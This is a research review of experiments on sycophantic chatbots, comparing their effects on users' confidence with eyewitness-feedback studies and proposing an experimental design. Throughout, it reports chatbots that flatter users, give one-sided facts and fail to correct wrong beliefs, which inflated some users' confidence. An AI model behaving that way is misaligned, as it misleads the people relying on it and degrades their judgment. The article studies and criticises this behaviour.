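Bo and colleagues then separated beliefs that had been right at the start from beliefs that had been wrong. Neither chatbot reliably changed students' confidence in the right ones. The corrective chatbot moved the wrong ones towards the truth, while the sycophantic one left them roughly where they were. The sycophantic chatbot harmed students by failing to correct them, and their confidence separated true statements from false ones less well than that of students who had used the corrective chatbot. The harm in the eyewitness experiments is different, because an officer's remark makes a mistaken witness surer than she would have been if he had said nothing, whereas the students' confidence in their wrong beliefs did not measurably rise.

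The paper's claim that sycophancy "reinforces" misconceptions is therefore stronger than its evidence. Showing reinforcement would require a comparison with students who worked alone or received neutral replies. The sample was also small and came from one university, and the effect on beliefs seems to have been mostly among students who used chatbots less often in daily life. The statistical model estimates a loss 17 points smaller for frequent users, so they show very little loss.

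Bo and colleagues had the students write down their own ideas about what was wrong before they started, because people in pilot tests tended to just ask the chatbot to find the problem. When a user expresses no opinion, a sycophantic chatbot has nothing to agree with, and the two versions behaved much alike. The results therefore apply to people who bring their own answer, like the man with the home office, and less to people who ask the chatbot for one.

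Few students realised that one chatbot was flattering their ideas. Seventeen of the 24 either noticed no difference between the two chatbots or described one unrelated to agreement, and on average students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Several who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. However, students correctly rated their program as more improved after working with the corrective chatbot. They did not report that the sycophantic chatbot had made them more confident in their ideas than the corrective one, but the eyewitness experiments showed that people are poor judges of such influences.

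Correction didn't always work, either. One student told the corrective chatbot that his model couldn't be overfitting (learning accidental details of its training examples) because it used only six facts about each person. The chatbot told him directly that this was wrong, but he ignored the advice and later rated its reliability low because it had insisted on a problem he still didn't believe in.

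### Picking up an AI's confidence

A chatbot that replies "Yes, definitely" conveys certainty as well as agreement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take on the confidence that an AI displays. They gave 270 Americans eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and working hours, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 such questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again, and stated their confidence in each answer.

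The AI was a conventional prediction program that displayed an answer and a confidence percentage. It was right on 80% of its questions, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Even in the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. Any change in this initial confidence must have come from something other than the AI's answer to that question, such as the percentages they had seen on earlier questions.

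When the AI was present, participants' average confidence moved closer to 80.4%. It was still closer in the last 40 questions, after the AI was gone, than at the start. Half of the participants learned after every answer whether it was right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and by the final stage the change from the first stage was no longer statistically reliable. The AI's role as adviser, equal partner or decision-maker made no clear difference.

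Participants were right 64% of the time, and this did not change over the three stages. The AI's confidence in its own predictions was no evidence that theirs had improved. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence made their calibration worse. For the 25 who were more confident than the AI, moving towards its level brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. A less confident AI might have improved most participants' calibration.

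Li and colleagues had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so if practice alone made them surer, the gap between their confidence and the AI's would also have shrunk. The researchers reply that some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, which a general boost to confidence would not explain. But people who score unusually high on one measurement tend to score nearer the average on the next, whatever happens in between, so this drop doesn't rule out practice as the cause of the other participants' gains. The weaker effect among people who learned their results is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because those people had a more relevant guide to their own ability than the AI's percentages.

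The experiment also gives a rough measure of discrimination between people. In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of .17. This fell to .06 with the AI present and to .03 after it had gone. Li and colleagues conclude that the link between confidence and accuracy was disrupted, but a fall of this size in a group of 270 could easily be due to chance. Participants also differed little in skill. Their scores over 120 questions had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, and chance alone could have produced about 4.4 if everyone had been equally skilled. The correlations also don't show whether a given person was more often right when she felt surer, which is what someone listening to her would want to know.

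When the AI acted as an adviser, participants could revise their answers after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence in their first answers differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points, but their average confidence in their final answers differed by only 3.0. Confidence in final answers was closest to the AI's when those answers agreed with its prediction. Some of this shift is reasonable, because this AI was more accurate than the participants and its confidence was well calibrated. That justification would not apply to a chatbot that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, although Li and colleagues caution that confidence expressed in words may not affect people as percentages do.

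### Does any help from AI make people surer?

Help from an assistant may also make people more confident, whether or not it agrees with them. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked without it. The researchers offered both groups a bonus for judging their own scores accurately.

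People who used ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems on average and thought they had solved 17.1. People who worked alone solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates by 3.5. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems, so ChatGPT users were on average no more overconfident than people without AI. The title of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes further than this comparison supports.

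Agreement probably had little to do with the higher self-assessments. Of the 246 participants in the first study, 59% said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, typically pasting in the problems and accepting its answers. Those people often had no answer of their own for it to agree with. They may have been judging ChatGPT's ability as much as their own. Before they started, participants expected ChatGPT alone to solve about 16.5 of the problems, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers tested it.

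The first study also measured discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and averaged 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average here was 0.62, which is poor, and 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance. But the study had no comparable group without AI, so it can't show that ChatGPT was responsible. It may just be hard for people to tell when they are wrong on these problems.

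*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) did include such a group. In it, 704 British adults practised sums with fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave hints and, when asked, complete answers. Everyone then took a six-question test without AI and rated their confidence in each answer. People who had practised alone got 65% of the questions right, and those who had practised with the assistant, without any added feedback or rewards, got 62%. Because the two groups were about equally accurate, differences in skill should do little to distort a comparison of their confidence. However, six answers per person are too few to reliably reveal a modest loss of discrimination. If such a comparison showed that AI help alone leaves discrimination intact, a loss after an assistant's agreement would be easier to attribute to the agreement.

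A rise in average confidence could also come from the help itself. Players who used the default assistant in the number game became 5.4 points surer, but this may have been simply because they had talked to a fluent and apparently competent chatbot. That can't explain why confirming examples raised confidence while contradicting ones lowered it, because both groups used a chatbot. It also can't explain the results from the students who worked with both a sycophantic and a corrective assistant.

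Comparing two chatbots doesn't remove every such explanation, because agreeable replies may also be longer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of the research, describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which ones were right. In the robbery experiment, the affirming chatbot wrote replies of around 60 words, with invented details about what the evidence showed, while the scripted one moved on to the next question. The people who were surer of their false memories a week later had been told they were right, but they had also read much more about a car that wasn't there, which may have added to their confidence.

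## Experiments on opinions, personal conflicts and choices

Researchers can't mark an opinion about gun control right or wrong, so experiments on opinions can show that people became more convinced, but usually not whether that was an error or a sensible response to a good argument. The partial exceptions are personal conflicts in which outsiders had agreed who was at fault and decisions about money for which researchers could calculate the best answer.

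Unlike the experiments with the number puzzle and the faulty code, some of these include people who had no relevant conversation with an AI. Comparing the other participants with them can show whether agreement raised confidence or criticism lowered it.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes their methods in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, both before and after a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o.

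One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot. A second group's chatbot had instructions to validate their views, and a third group's had instructions to question them. The fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. This group is a useful control because its members also answered the questions twice and talked to a fluent chatbot. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

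People became more certain and more extreme in their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and less certain and less extreme after talking to the disagreeable one. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that certainty rose by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68 with the sycophantic chatbot, while extremity fell by 2.28 points with the disagreeable one. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation about subjects on which many people have held firm views for years.

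The default chatbot did not significantly increase how extreme people's attitudes were, which surprised the researchers. Iyer infers that it did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. That may be right, but a chatbot can also agree with people without making their attitudes more extreme. The result also doesn't settle whether the default chatbot made people feel more certain, because it concerns only extremity.

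Sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This change is hard to explain as reasonable learning, because a few minutes of agreement about immigration provides almost no evidence of how empathetic someone is. Similarly, confirming feedback leads eyewitnesses to say they had a better view and paid closer attention, as well as to report more certainty.

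### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot can tell a supporter of gun control that her view is thoughtful, and it can also give her statistics that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). The sycophantic chatbots either provided facts or only validated the user, and the disagreeable ones either provided facts or only disagreed.

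When the chatbots provided facts, people who had talked to a sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to a disagreeable one. When the chatbots provided no facts, the researchers detected no difference. They conclude that one-sided facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation made people enjoy the conversation.

In the eyewitness experiments, by contrast, "Good, you identified the suspect" raises witnesses' confidence a great deal even though it contains no facts about the crime, probably because they think the officer knows the answer. When a chatbot calls someone's opinion on abortion reasonable, it isn't reporting an answer that she lacks, so she has little reason to become surer. But the man asking about his home office may well believe that the chatbot knows the tax rules, so a bare "yes, that's right" could still raise his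 confidence. The experiment on political opinions doesn't test that.

The result is closer to that of the number game, where examples chosen to fit people's guesses mattered far more than the chatbot's enthusiasm.

The reported comparisons are between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, so some of the gap may have come from opposing facts that weakened people's views. Each group also had fewer than 300 people, so the researchers could have missed an effect of validation alone if it was as small as the effects in the first experiment.

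People who know that a source has picked its facts to please them can give those facts less weight. But Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They were right about the disagreeable chatbots, which had instructions to challenge whatever view a user expressed, but they missed the same fault in the chatbots that agreed with them. They were therefore least likely to discount the sycophantic chatbots' information, which most needed discounting.

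### Quarrels in which the user may be at fault

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. Two used written scenarios based on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four conflicts in which the forum's users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o's answer had supported the poster. Each participant imagined being the poster and read a reply that either endorsed what the poster had done or agreed with the forum's users that it was wrong. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated from 1 to 7 how far they were "in the right".

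In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic and endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while the other was more critical.

The published differences and percentages imply the approximate averages in this table.

| Experiment | People | Average "in the right" after criticism | Average after endorsement | Difference |
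|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.04 (62%) |
| Scenarios, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.53 (43%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.04 (25%) |

The percentages overstate the effects because they depend on a scale that happens to start at 1. In points, the differences are about a sixth to a third of the scale's full range, which is still a lot for a single reply or a short chat. Participants' behaviour also changed. In their letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

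All the written scenarios described someone whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. If we accept that verdict, endorsement led people towards the wrong answer. But as with culprit-absent lineups, we can't use the results to measure discrimination. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault.

As in the number game, a change in the ratings may also reflect a change of answer. In the scenarios, the average rating was below the middle of the scale after criticism and above it after endorsement, so many people probably reached a different verdict. They were also imagining someone else's quarrel, so they had no view to start with. The live chat is a better parallel, because people brought their own version of events and both averages were above the middle.

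Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as implied approval. A group that received no reply would have avoided this problem. The averages after endorsement were almost the same in the three experiments, but the averages after criticism varied by nearly a point. People may resist criticism of their own behaviour more than criticism of a character's, or may start out feeling more in the right about their own quarrels.

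A warm, human-like reply and a neutral, machine-like one had about the same effect on how right people felt. It also made little difference to how right they felt whether the researchers attributed the same reply to a person or to an AI. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

People who considered the adviser objective were influenced more strongly, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This fits the finding that people see agreeable chatbots as unbiased, although they may also call an adviser objective because they have already accepted its advice.

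### Little difference between assistants

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three proposals with an AI: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two versions instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. People rated their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion.

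Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly among the four versions. The rise is almost a tenth of the scale's range, more than twice the increase in certainty with the sycophantic chatbot in the gun control experiment. But everyone in this study discussed the proposals with an AI, so, as in the number game, some of the rise may have come from thinking about the question for longer.

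The lack of a significant difference is also only weak evidence that style doesn't matter. Each version had about 50 users, compared with about 270 per group in the gun control experiment. A study of this size could easily miss a rise of 4 percentage points, which would be about 0.16 on a five-point scale.

Naveed and Fain also counted the discussions after which people were less confident than before.

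| Version of the assistant | Discussions after which confidence fell | Discussions after which opinions were stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Default | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9.7% | 26.4% |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the objective assistant as with the default one. This suggests that an assistant willing to disagree sometimes makes people less sure of themselves. The percentages represent only about 20 and 5 discussions, though, and the plausible range for the ratio runs from about 2 to 14. The overall comparison of the four versions also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many outcomes. Falls were more common with the strongly sycophantic assistant than with the default, whereas they should have been rarest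 with it if agreement protected people's confidence. Some people may have found its agreement hollow, or the difference may be due to chance.

A fall in confidence isn't necessarily a good outcome either. The study could not distinguish people who had good reason to be less sure, because they had heard a strong objection to the four-day week, from people who gave way to a poor one. People in the study also trusted the objective assistant less than the default one (an average of 3.7 against 4.3 out of 5), even though it was instructed to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful.

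### Advice that moved people away from their first inclination

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against a simple account of sycophancy. They gave about 1,500 Americans decisions that economists often study, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and how much tax a person with a certain income would owe. Each participant made ten of the 30 decisions, many of them for real money.

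For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a lot or giving little. They then either chose immediately or discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing. The default chatbot had no instructions about agreement. A more sycophantic one had instructions to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Every participant experienced all three conditions, in different decisions.

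The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic by the researchers' measures. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 decisions. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices differed by about one standard deviation without a chatbot, and the gap was about a fifth smaller after a conversation with the default chatbot. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that conversations like these would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

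| Compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of the two sides | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two sides in confidence about which direction is best | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, decisions with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other decisions | +0.13 | +0.20 |
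| Size of errors, decisions with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

People became surer of their final choice after talking to either chatbot, but that choice may have differed from their first inclination. Someone who was leaning towards giving the stranger little, for example, might settle on half and feel confident about that. The second row of the table, which shows how strongly people favoured the direction in which they had first leaned, is therefore closer to the question of whether agreement inflates confidence. This measure rose with the more sycophantic chatbot. It fell slightly with the default chatbot, but the fall was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers adjusted for differences among people and tasks.

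On the seven decisions that had a right answer, people who used the default chatbot made smaller errors and became more certain, so at least some of the extra certainty was justified. With the more sycophantic chatbot, certainty rose at least as much, but the evidence that accuracy improved was weaker. After the same adjustment, the reduction in errors fell from 0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot therefore seems to have raised confidence more than the gain in accuracy justified, although the direct comparison of the two chatbots on these seven decisions is too imprecise to establish this. The published results are also averages, so they don't show whether people who got the answer badly wrong gained as much certainty as people who got it nearly right, which we would need to know to assess discrimination.

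Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the default chatbot gave people useful information along with its agreement. They reproduce a conversation about a game in which three strangers each have $3 and decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 20% before the players split it equally. The user was leaning towards contributing little. The default chatbot said this was tempting, but it worked out what everyone would receive under several arrangements and said that it would probably contribute a moderate amount itself. The user put in $1.61. In another conversation about the game, the more sycophantic chatbot told a user with the same leaning to trust their instincts, and that user contributed nothing. Two conversations are weak evidence, but the first shows how a chatbot can agree with someone and still give reasons to reconsider.

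The researchers also tested other explanations. If people had moved away from their leaning because flattery put them off, the more sycophantic chatbot should have had a larger effect, but its effect was smaller. If people had only needed more time to think, conversations that took longer should have moved them more, but those conversations didn't. The chatbots might also have brought the two sides closer together by making people choose more randomly, which probably explains some of the result for the three decisions with only two options. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choice for those three, the overall reduction in the gap was still 0.14 standard deviations, down from 0.22. Random choices also can't explain why people became more accurate.

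These decisions may have been unusually easy to influence. People rarely care much about how they split $3 in an experiment, and most had probably never faced many of the problems before. The researchers also wrote an opening message that stated the user's leaning, and about 86% of conversations began with it unchanged. The message gave the chatbot something to agree with, but a leaning that someone picks from two buttons is weaker than a view about abortion or a quarrel with a sister.

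### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. The table leaves out results on number puzzles, computer code and other tasks with scored answers.

| Subject | Default chatbot against no relevant chat | Very agreeable chatbot against no relevant chat | Agreeable chatbot against a critical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | No significant rise in extremity | Certainty up about 4 percentage points | More extreme views, if the chatbots provided facts |
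| Personal conflicts | Not tested | Not tested | 1.0 to 2.0 points more "in the right", out of 7 |
| Policy proposals | Not tested | Not tested | No significant difference in average confidence |
| Economic decisions | No rise in confidence about the first leaning | Confidence about the first leaning up 0.12 standard deviations | Not tested |

The largest differences come from comparing agreement with criticism, so they may partly reflect criticism lowering people's conviction. Compared with no relevant conversation, a very agreeable chatbot had a small but consistently positive effect, but researchers did not find that a default chatbot strengthened people's original views. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments on personal conflicts don't show how using an AI compares with deciding alone.

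The choice of comparison also helps explain why studies disagree about what users like. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to one that told them they were wrong. In the experiments on economic decisions, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in satisfaction between the default and either sycophantic version. So people seem to dislike contradiction but don't necessarily want more agreement than assistants already give.

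A chatbot's effect also depends on how sycophantic it is. The best evidence comes from the economic decisions, in which the same people made the same kinds of decision with chatbots that differed only in one instruction. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose from 62% to 77%, and the moderating effect on people's choices almost disappeared. That chatbot was also more one-sided than any of the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Results from chatbots heavily instructed to be sycophantic may therefore exaggerate the effects of ordinary ones, at least for decisions like these.

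The content of a reply seems to matter more than its manner. Across the economic decisions, the share of supporting considerations was a better predictor of how far people moved than agreement was, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Similarly, one-sided facts changed political attitudes while validation alone did not, and a warm tone did not change how right people felt about a conflict. In the conflict research, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they too left out information that might have changed the user's mind.

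An agreeable assistant may therefore do little harm as long as it provides the missing information. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the same four assistants. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ detectably among the assistants. Even the strongly sycophantic assistant evidently gave some useful suggestions, although the emails were simple and people might have improved them without help.

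The topic may also matter, but there is less evidence for this. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy could be more harmful when a question touches people's identity or self-image. Yet the default chatbot did not make views on gun control significantly more extreme, and that issue surely touches many Americans' identity. Among the economic decisions, the default chatbot's moderating effect was about half as large on moral questions as on others (0.07 standard deviations against 0.16), but this difference could be due to chance.

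Experience with AI might matter too. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than others did (0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.10). Similarly, in the experiment with faulty code, the sycophantic chatbot did little damage to frequent users' beliefs. Frequent users may have learned to discount agreement, or they may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot. However, Cheng and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with AI weakened the effect of endorsement.

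Personal conflicts remain the most worrying case. A chatbot can work out the payoffs of a game or look up a tax rule regardless of the user's view. When someone describes a quarrel, it usually gets only one side, and the information most likely to change the user's mind is what the other person would say. The sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed people about as often as ordinary assistants do, so using it was probably close to normal use. Its users rated themselves one point more in the right than people who had talked to a critic did, but there was no comparison group that thought about their quarrel alone. We therefore don't know whether an ordinary assistant makes people more self-righteous or just fails to make them less so.

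## Comparing effect sizes and designing a direct test

Experimenters usually ask eyewitnesses how certain they were when they made their choice, but ask AI users how certain they are now. Suppose the man with the home office was 60% sure before he consulted the chatbot. If he says afterward that he is now 80% sure, he may have weighed the reply sensibly. But if he says he was 80% sure before he asked, he is mistaken, whatever the chatbot's agreement was worth.

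### Past and present certainty

Wells and colleagues asked their students how certain they had been, so the 29-point difference in remembered certainty is an error. The same difference might have been reasonable if the question had been about their current certainty. The experimenter apparently knew the answer, so a student who trusted him had good reason to become almost certain, and an average of 70% would look cautious.

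A researcher can't tell how much of a rise in an AI user's current confidence is unjustified without knowing how much evidence the AI's reply gave that the user was right.

Asking people how confident they are now, rather than how confident they were earlier, may change what the results mean more than how large they are. In the eyewitness experiment that asked different people each question after confirming feedback, the average answers were almost the same. AI users might also fail to distinguish their current confidence from their earlier confidence, but the main AI experiments have not asked them to recall their earlier confidence.

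### Effects from both fields

One AI experiment resembles the eyewitness procedure more closely than the others. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each case, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After an AI voice recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, they chose again and rated their confidence again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations and decided at random when the AI would agree, so its agreement was no evidence that a participant was right.

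This table sets that experiment beside the others. A dash means that the averages alone are not enough to calculate d.

| People and message | Question about | Compared with | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in 20 articles, confirming feedback | Mostly the past | No feedback | Various scales | 0.98 |
| 253 student witnesses, confirming feedback | The past | No feedback | 70% against 41% | 1.19 |
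| The same students | The past | Hearing they were wrong | 70% against 44% | 1.06 |
| Witnesses to the football fans' attack, "most people agreed" | The present | "Most people disagreed" | 45% against 19% highly confident | About 0.7 |
| Symptom cases, AI agreed | The present | AI disagreed | +0.96 against −0.09, scale of 1 to 7 | About 1.1 |
| Number game, examples fitted the guess | The present | Examples contradicted the guess | +9.5 against −20.6, scale of 0 to 100 | 1.04 |
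| Number game, default assistant | The present | The same players' first rating | +5.4, scale of 0 to 100 | 0.24 |
| Policy proposals, four versions of an assistant | The present | The same people's first rating | +0.38, five-point scale | — |
| Personal conflicts, chatbot endorsed the user | The present | Chatbot criticised the user | 5.2 against 4.2, scale of 1 to 7 | — |
| Gun control, sycophantic chatbot | The present | A chat about pets | About +4 percentage points | — |
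| Economic decisions, very agreeable chatbot | The present | No chatbot | Gap between opposite leanings grew | 0.12 |
| Economic decisions, default chatbot | The present | No chatbot | Gap between opposite leanings shrank | −0.07 |

Three of these effect sizes are calculated from published results. The 1.06 is the difference between the two groups of students divided by their standard deviation of about 25 points. The 0.7 is based on the assumption that confidence follows a bell curve, and the 1.1 comes from the test statistic that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report.

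The number game's effect of 1.04 isn't directly comparable to the witness average of 0.98. The witness average compares confirming feedback with no feedback, while the 1.04 compares players who saw confirming examples with players who saw contradicting ones. The 1.04 therefore includes both the first group's rise in confidence and the second group's fall. The two groups ended up 30 points apart, and the fall accounts for 21 of those points.

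A fairer comparison for the 1.04 is the effect size of 1.06 between student witnesses who were told they were right and those told they were wrong. The two effects are almost the same size, but they arose in different ways. Students told they were wrong remembered being about as certain as students told nothing, so nearly all of the 1.06 came from telling students they were right.

The default assistant's effect size of 0.24 has no comparison group. Batista and Griffiths divided the average rise of 5.4 points by the standard deviation of the players' changes, 22.7. Some or all of that rise might have happened without an assistant, and the same is true of the 0.38-point rise that Naveed and Fain found after discussions of policy proposals.

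The 0.24 also uses a different yardstick from the witness effects, which divide by how much people's ratings differ from one another. If ratings before and after have the same standard deviation s and correlate at r, then

standard deviation of the changes = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

The standard deviation of the changes equals that of the ratings when r is 0.5. When r is 0.8, it is only 63% as large, so dividing the same rise by it gives a d about 1.6 times as large.

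Among the AI experiments in the table, only those on gun control and economic decisions compared agreement with no relevant conversation, the closest equivalent to the witness comparison. If certainty about gun control varied as much as the students' certainty did, a 4-point rise would be a d of about 0.16. These effects are far smaller than 0.98, but agreement about a factual question, such as a tax rule, might have a much larger one.

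### Experiments that come close

The symptom experiment used questions that an AI might plausibly answer better than the participants, and agreement raised confidence by 16% of the scale's range. The AI explained each recommendation in two or three sentences, for example by noting that the symptoms began after a large meal, as is typical of the diagnosis. A warm, human-like voice and a flat, machine-like one had nearly the same effect on confidence.

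Agreement raised confidence a great deal and disagreement hardly lowered it, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute partly to confirmation bias. But participants always rated the diagnosis they currently favoured. When the AI disagreed, they switched diagnoses in 46% of cases and were then slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24 points). When they kept their diagnosis despite the disagreement, their confidence in it fell by 0.36 points. Participants who switched had presumably lost a lot of confidence in their first diagnosis, but they didn't rate it again. Confidence in the first diagnosis may therefore have fallen as much after disagreement as it rose after agreement.

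The experiment also had no neutral reply, so some of the rise in confidence after agreement could have come from considering the case a second time. The researchers built each case from a disease in a public dataset, but no doctor checked the cases and the researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness. The results therefore can't show whether agreement made confidence less informative about whether a diagnosis was correct.

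*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured the quality of people's answers. Participants who felt more confident in themselves before a task gave more complete answers, and receiving AI advice did not change this relationship. This is mildly reassuring about AI advice in general, but participants gave these ratings before the task, so they provide little evidence about confidence after an AI has agreed with a particular answer.

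Bell and colleagues could score participants' answers, but the feedback described other people's choices, and the researchers did not record confidence before giving it. Participants in these experiments were never asked how sure they had been earlier.

### A direct test

An experiment could combine the useful parts of these studies as follows.

1. Participants answer 20 factual questions, each with four options. The researchers choose questions that people get right about half the time. The computer locks each answer, and the participant states how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100%.
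2. The researchers assign participants at random to one of four groups. One group receives no reply. A second receives a neutral reply, such as "Thank you. Here is the next question." A third reads "Yes, that's right" after every answer. The fourth receives truth-dependent feedback, which agrees with 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones and otherwise says "I don't think that's right."
3. Half of the people who receive replies read that an AI assistant wrote them, and the other half read that a person did.
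4. Half of the participants answer the final questions at once, and the other half answer them a week later. For each locked answer, they report how sure they are now and how sure they were when they first chose it, in random order.
5. Each participant then explains some of the answers on video to an interviewer who doesn't know which replies they received. A second set of people watches the videos and judges which answers were right.

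Locking the answers avoids the problem in the symptom experiment, because every rating refers to the participant's first choice. The test also needs a group that gets no reply, because people may take a neutral reply as approval.

The truth-dependent replies provide a benchmark for how much users should change their confidence. The assistant agrees with 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so its agreement should raise a user's confidence from 60% to 77%. These replies should also improve discrimination, because the assistant disagrees more often with wrong answers. If discrimination doesn't improve, participants are probably ignoring the replies.

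At the end, participants should estimate how often the source would agree with a right answer and how often with a wrong one. The ratio of these estimates is the likelihood ratio they believed in. Researchers could then distinguish users who overestimated the assistant's reliability from users who became more confident than their own estimates justified. They could also check whether 20 agreements in a row had made people suspicious.

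The two labels must imply that the person and the AI are equally knowledgeable. If participants think the person has an answer sheet and the AI doesn't, a difference between the labels will reflect that belief. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who took advice used it similarly whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a peer, so the label may make little difference.

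Recording users' confidence before the AI responds could weaken the effect. *Do prophylactics prevent inflation?* (Quinlivan, Neuschatz and colleagues, 2009) tested "earwitnesses", who tried to pick out an offender's voice from recordings that did not include it. Those who stated their certainty before receiving confirming feedback did not show the usual inflation when questioned immediately, but they did after a week. An experiment that recorded initial confidence and ended the same day might therefore find no effect, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that AI agreement is harmless.

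The test needs the one-week delay for this reason, and it also needs extra groups who don't state their initial confidence. Random assignment makes these groups similar to the others at the start, so researchers can still compare what the groups later remember.

One group should answer immediately and a different group after a week, because people tend to repeat their earlier answers. Wells and colleagues asked some of their students the same questions twice, two days apart, and the two answers about certainty correlated at .85 to .94.

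The judges should not be able to work out how many answers are right. Smalarz showed each evaluator two accurate and two mistaken witnesses, but told them that there would be five witnesses and that any number might be accurate. A test with AI users could do the same. Some judges should hear only how sure the user is, and others should also hear the user's reasons.

### Analysing the answers

The first result to calculate is the average rise from initial to current confidence after unconditional agreement, minus the average rise after a neutral reply. The same calculation with retrospective confidence in place of current confidence gives the error in memory, which is the figure to compare with the witness effects.

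Researchers then draw a calibration curve by sorting the answers by stated confidence and plotting the share that are correct at each level. If people are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, the curve is 20 percentage points below perfect calibration at that level. A curve that is lower after the assistant agrees shows overconfidence.

For discrimination, the measure is the AUC (area under the curve), with ties counted as half:

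AUC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

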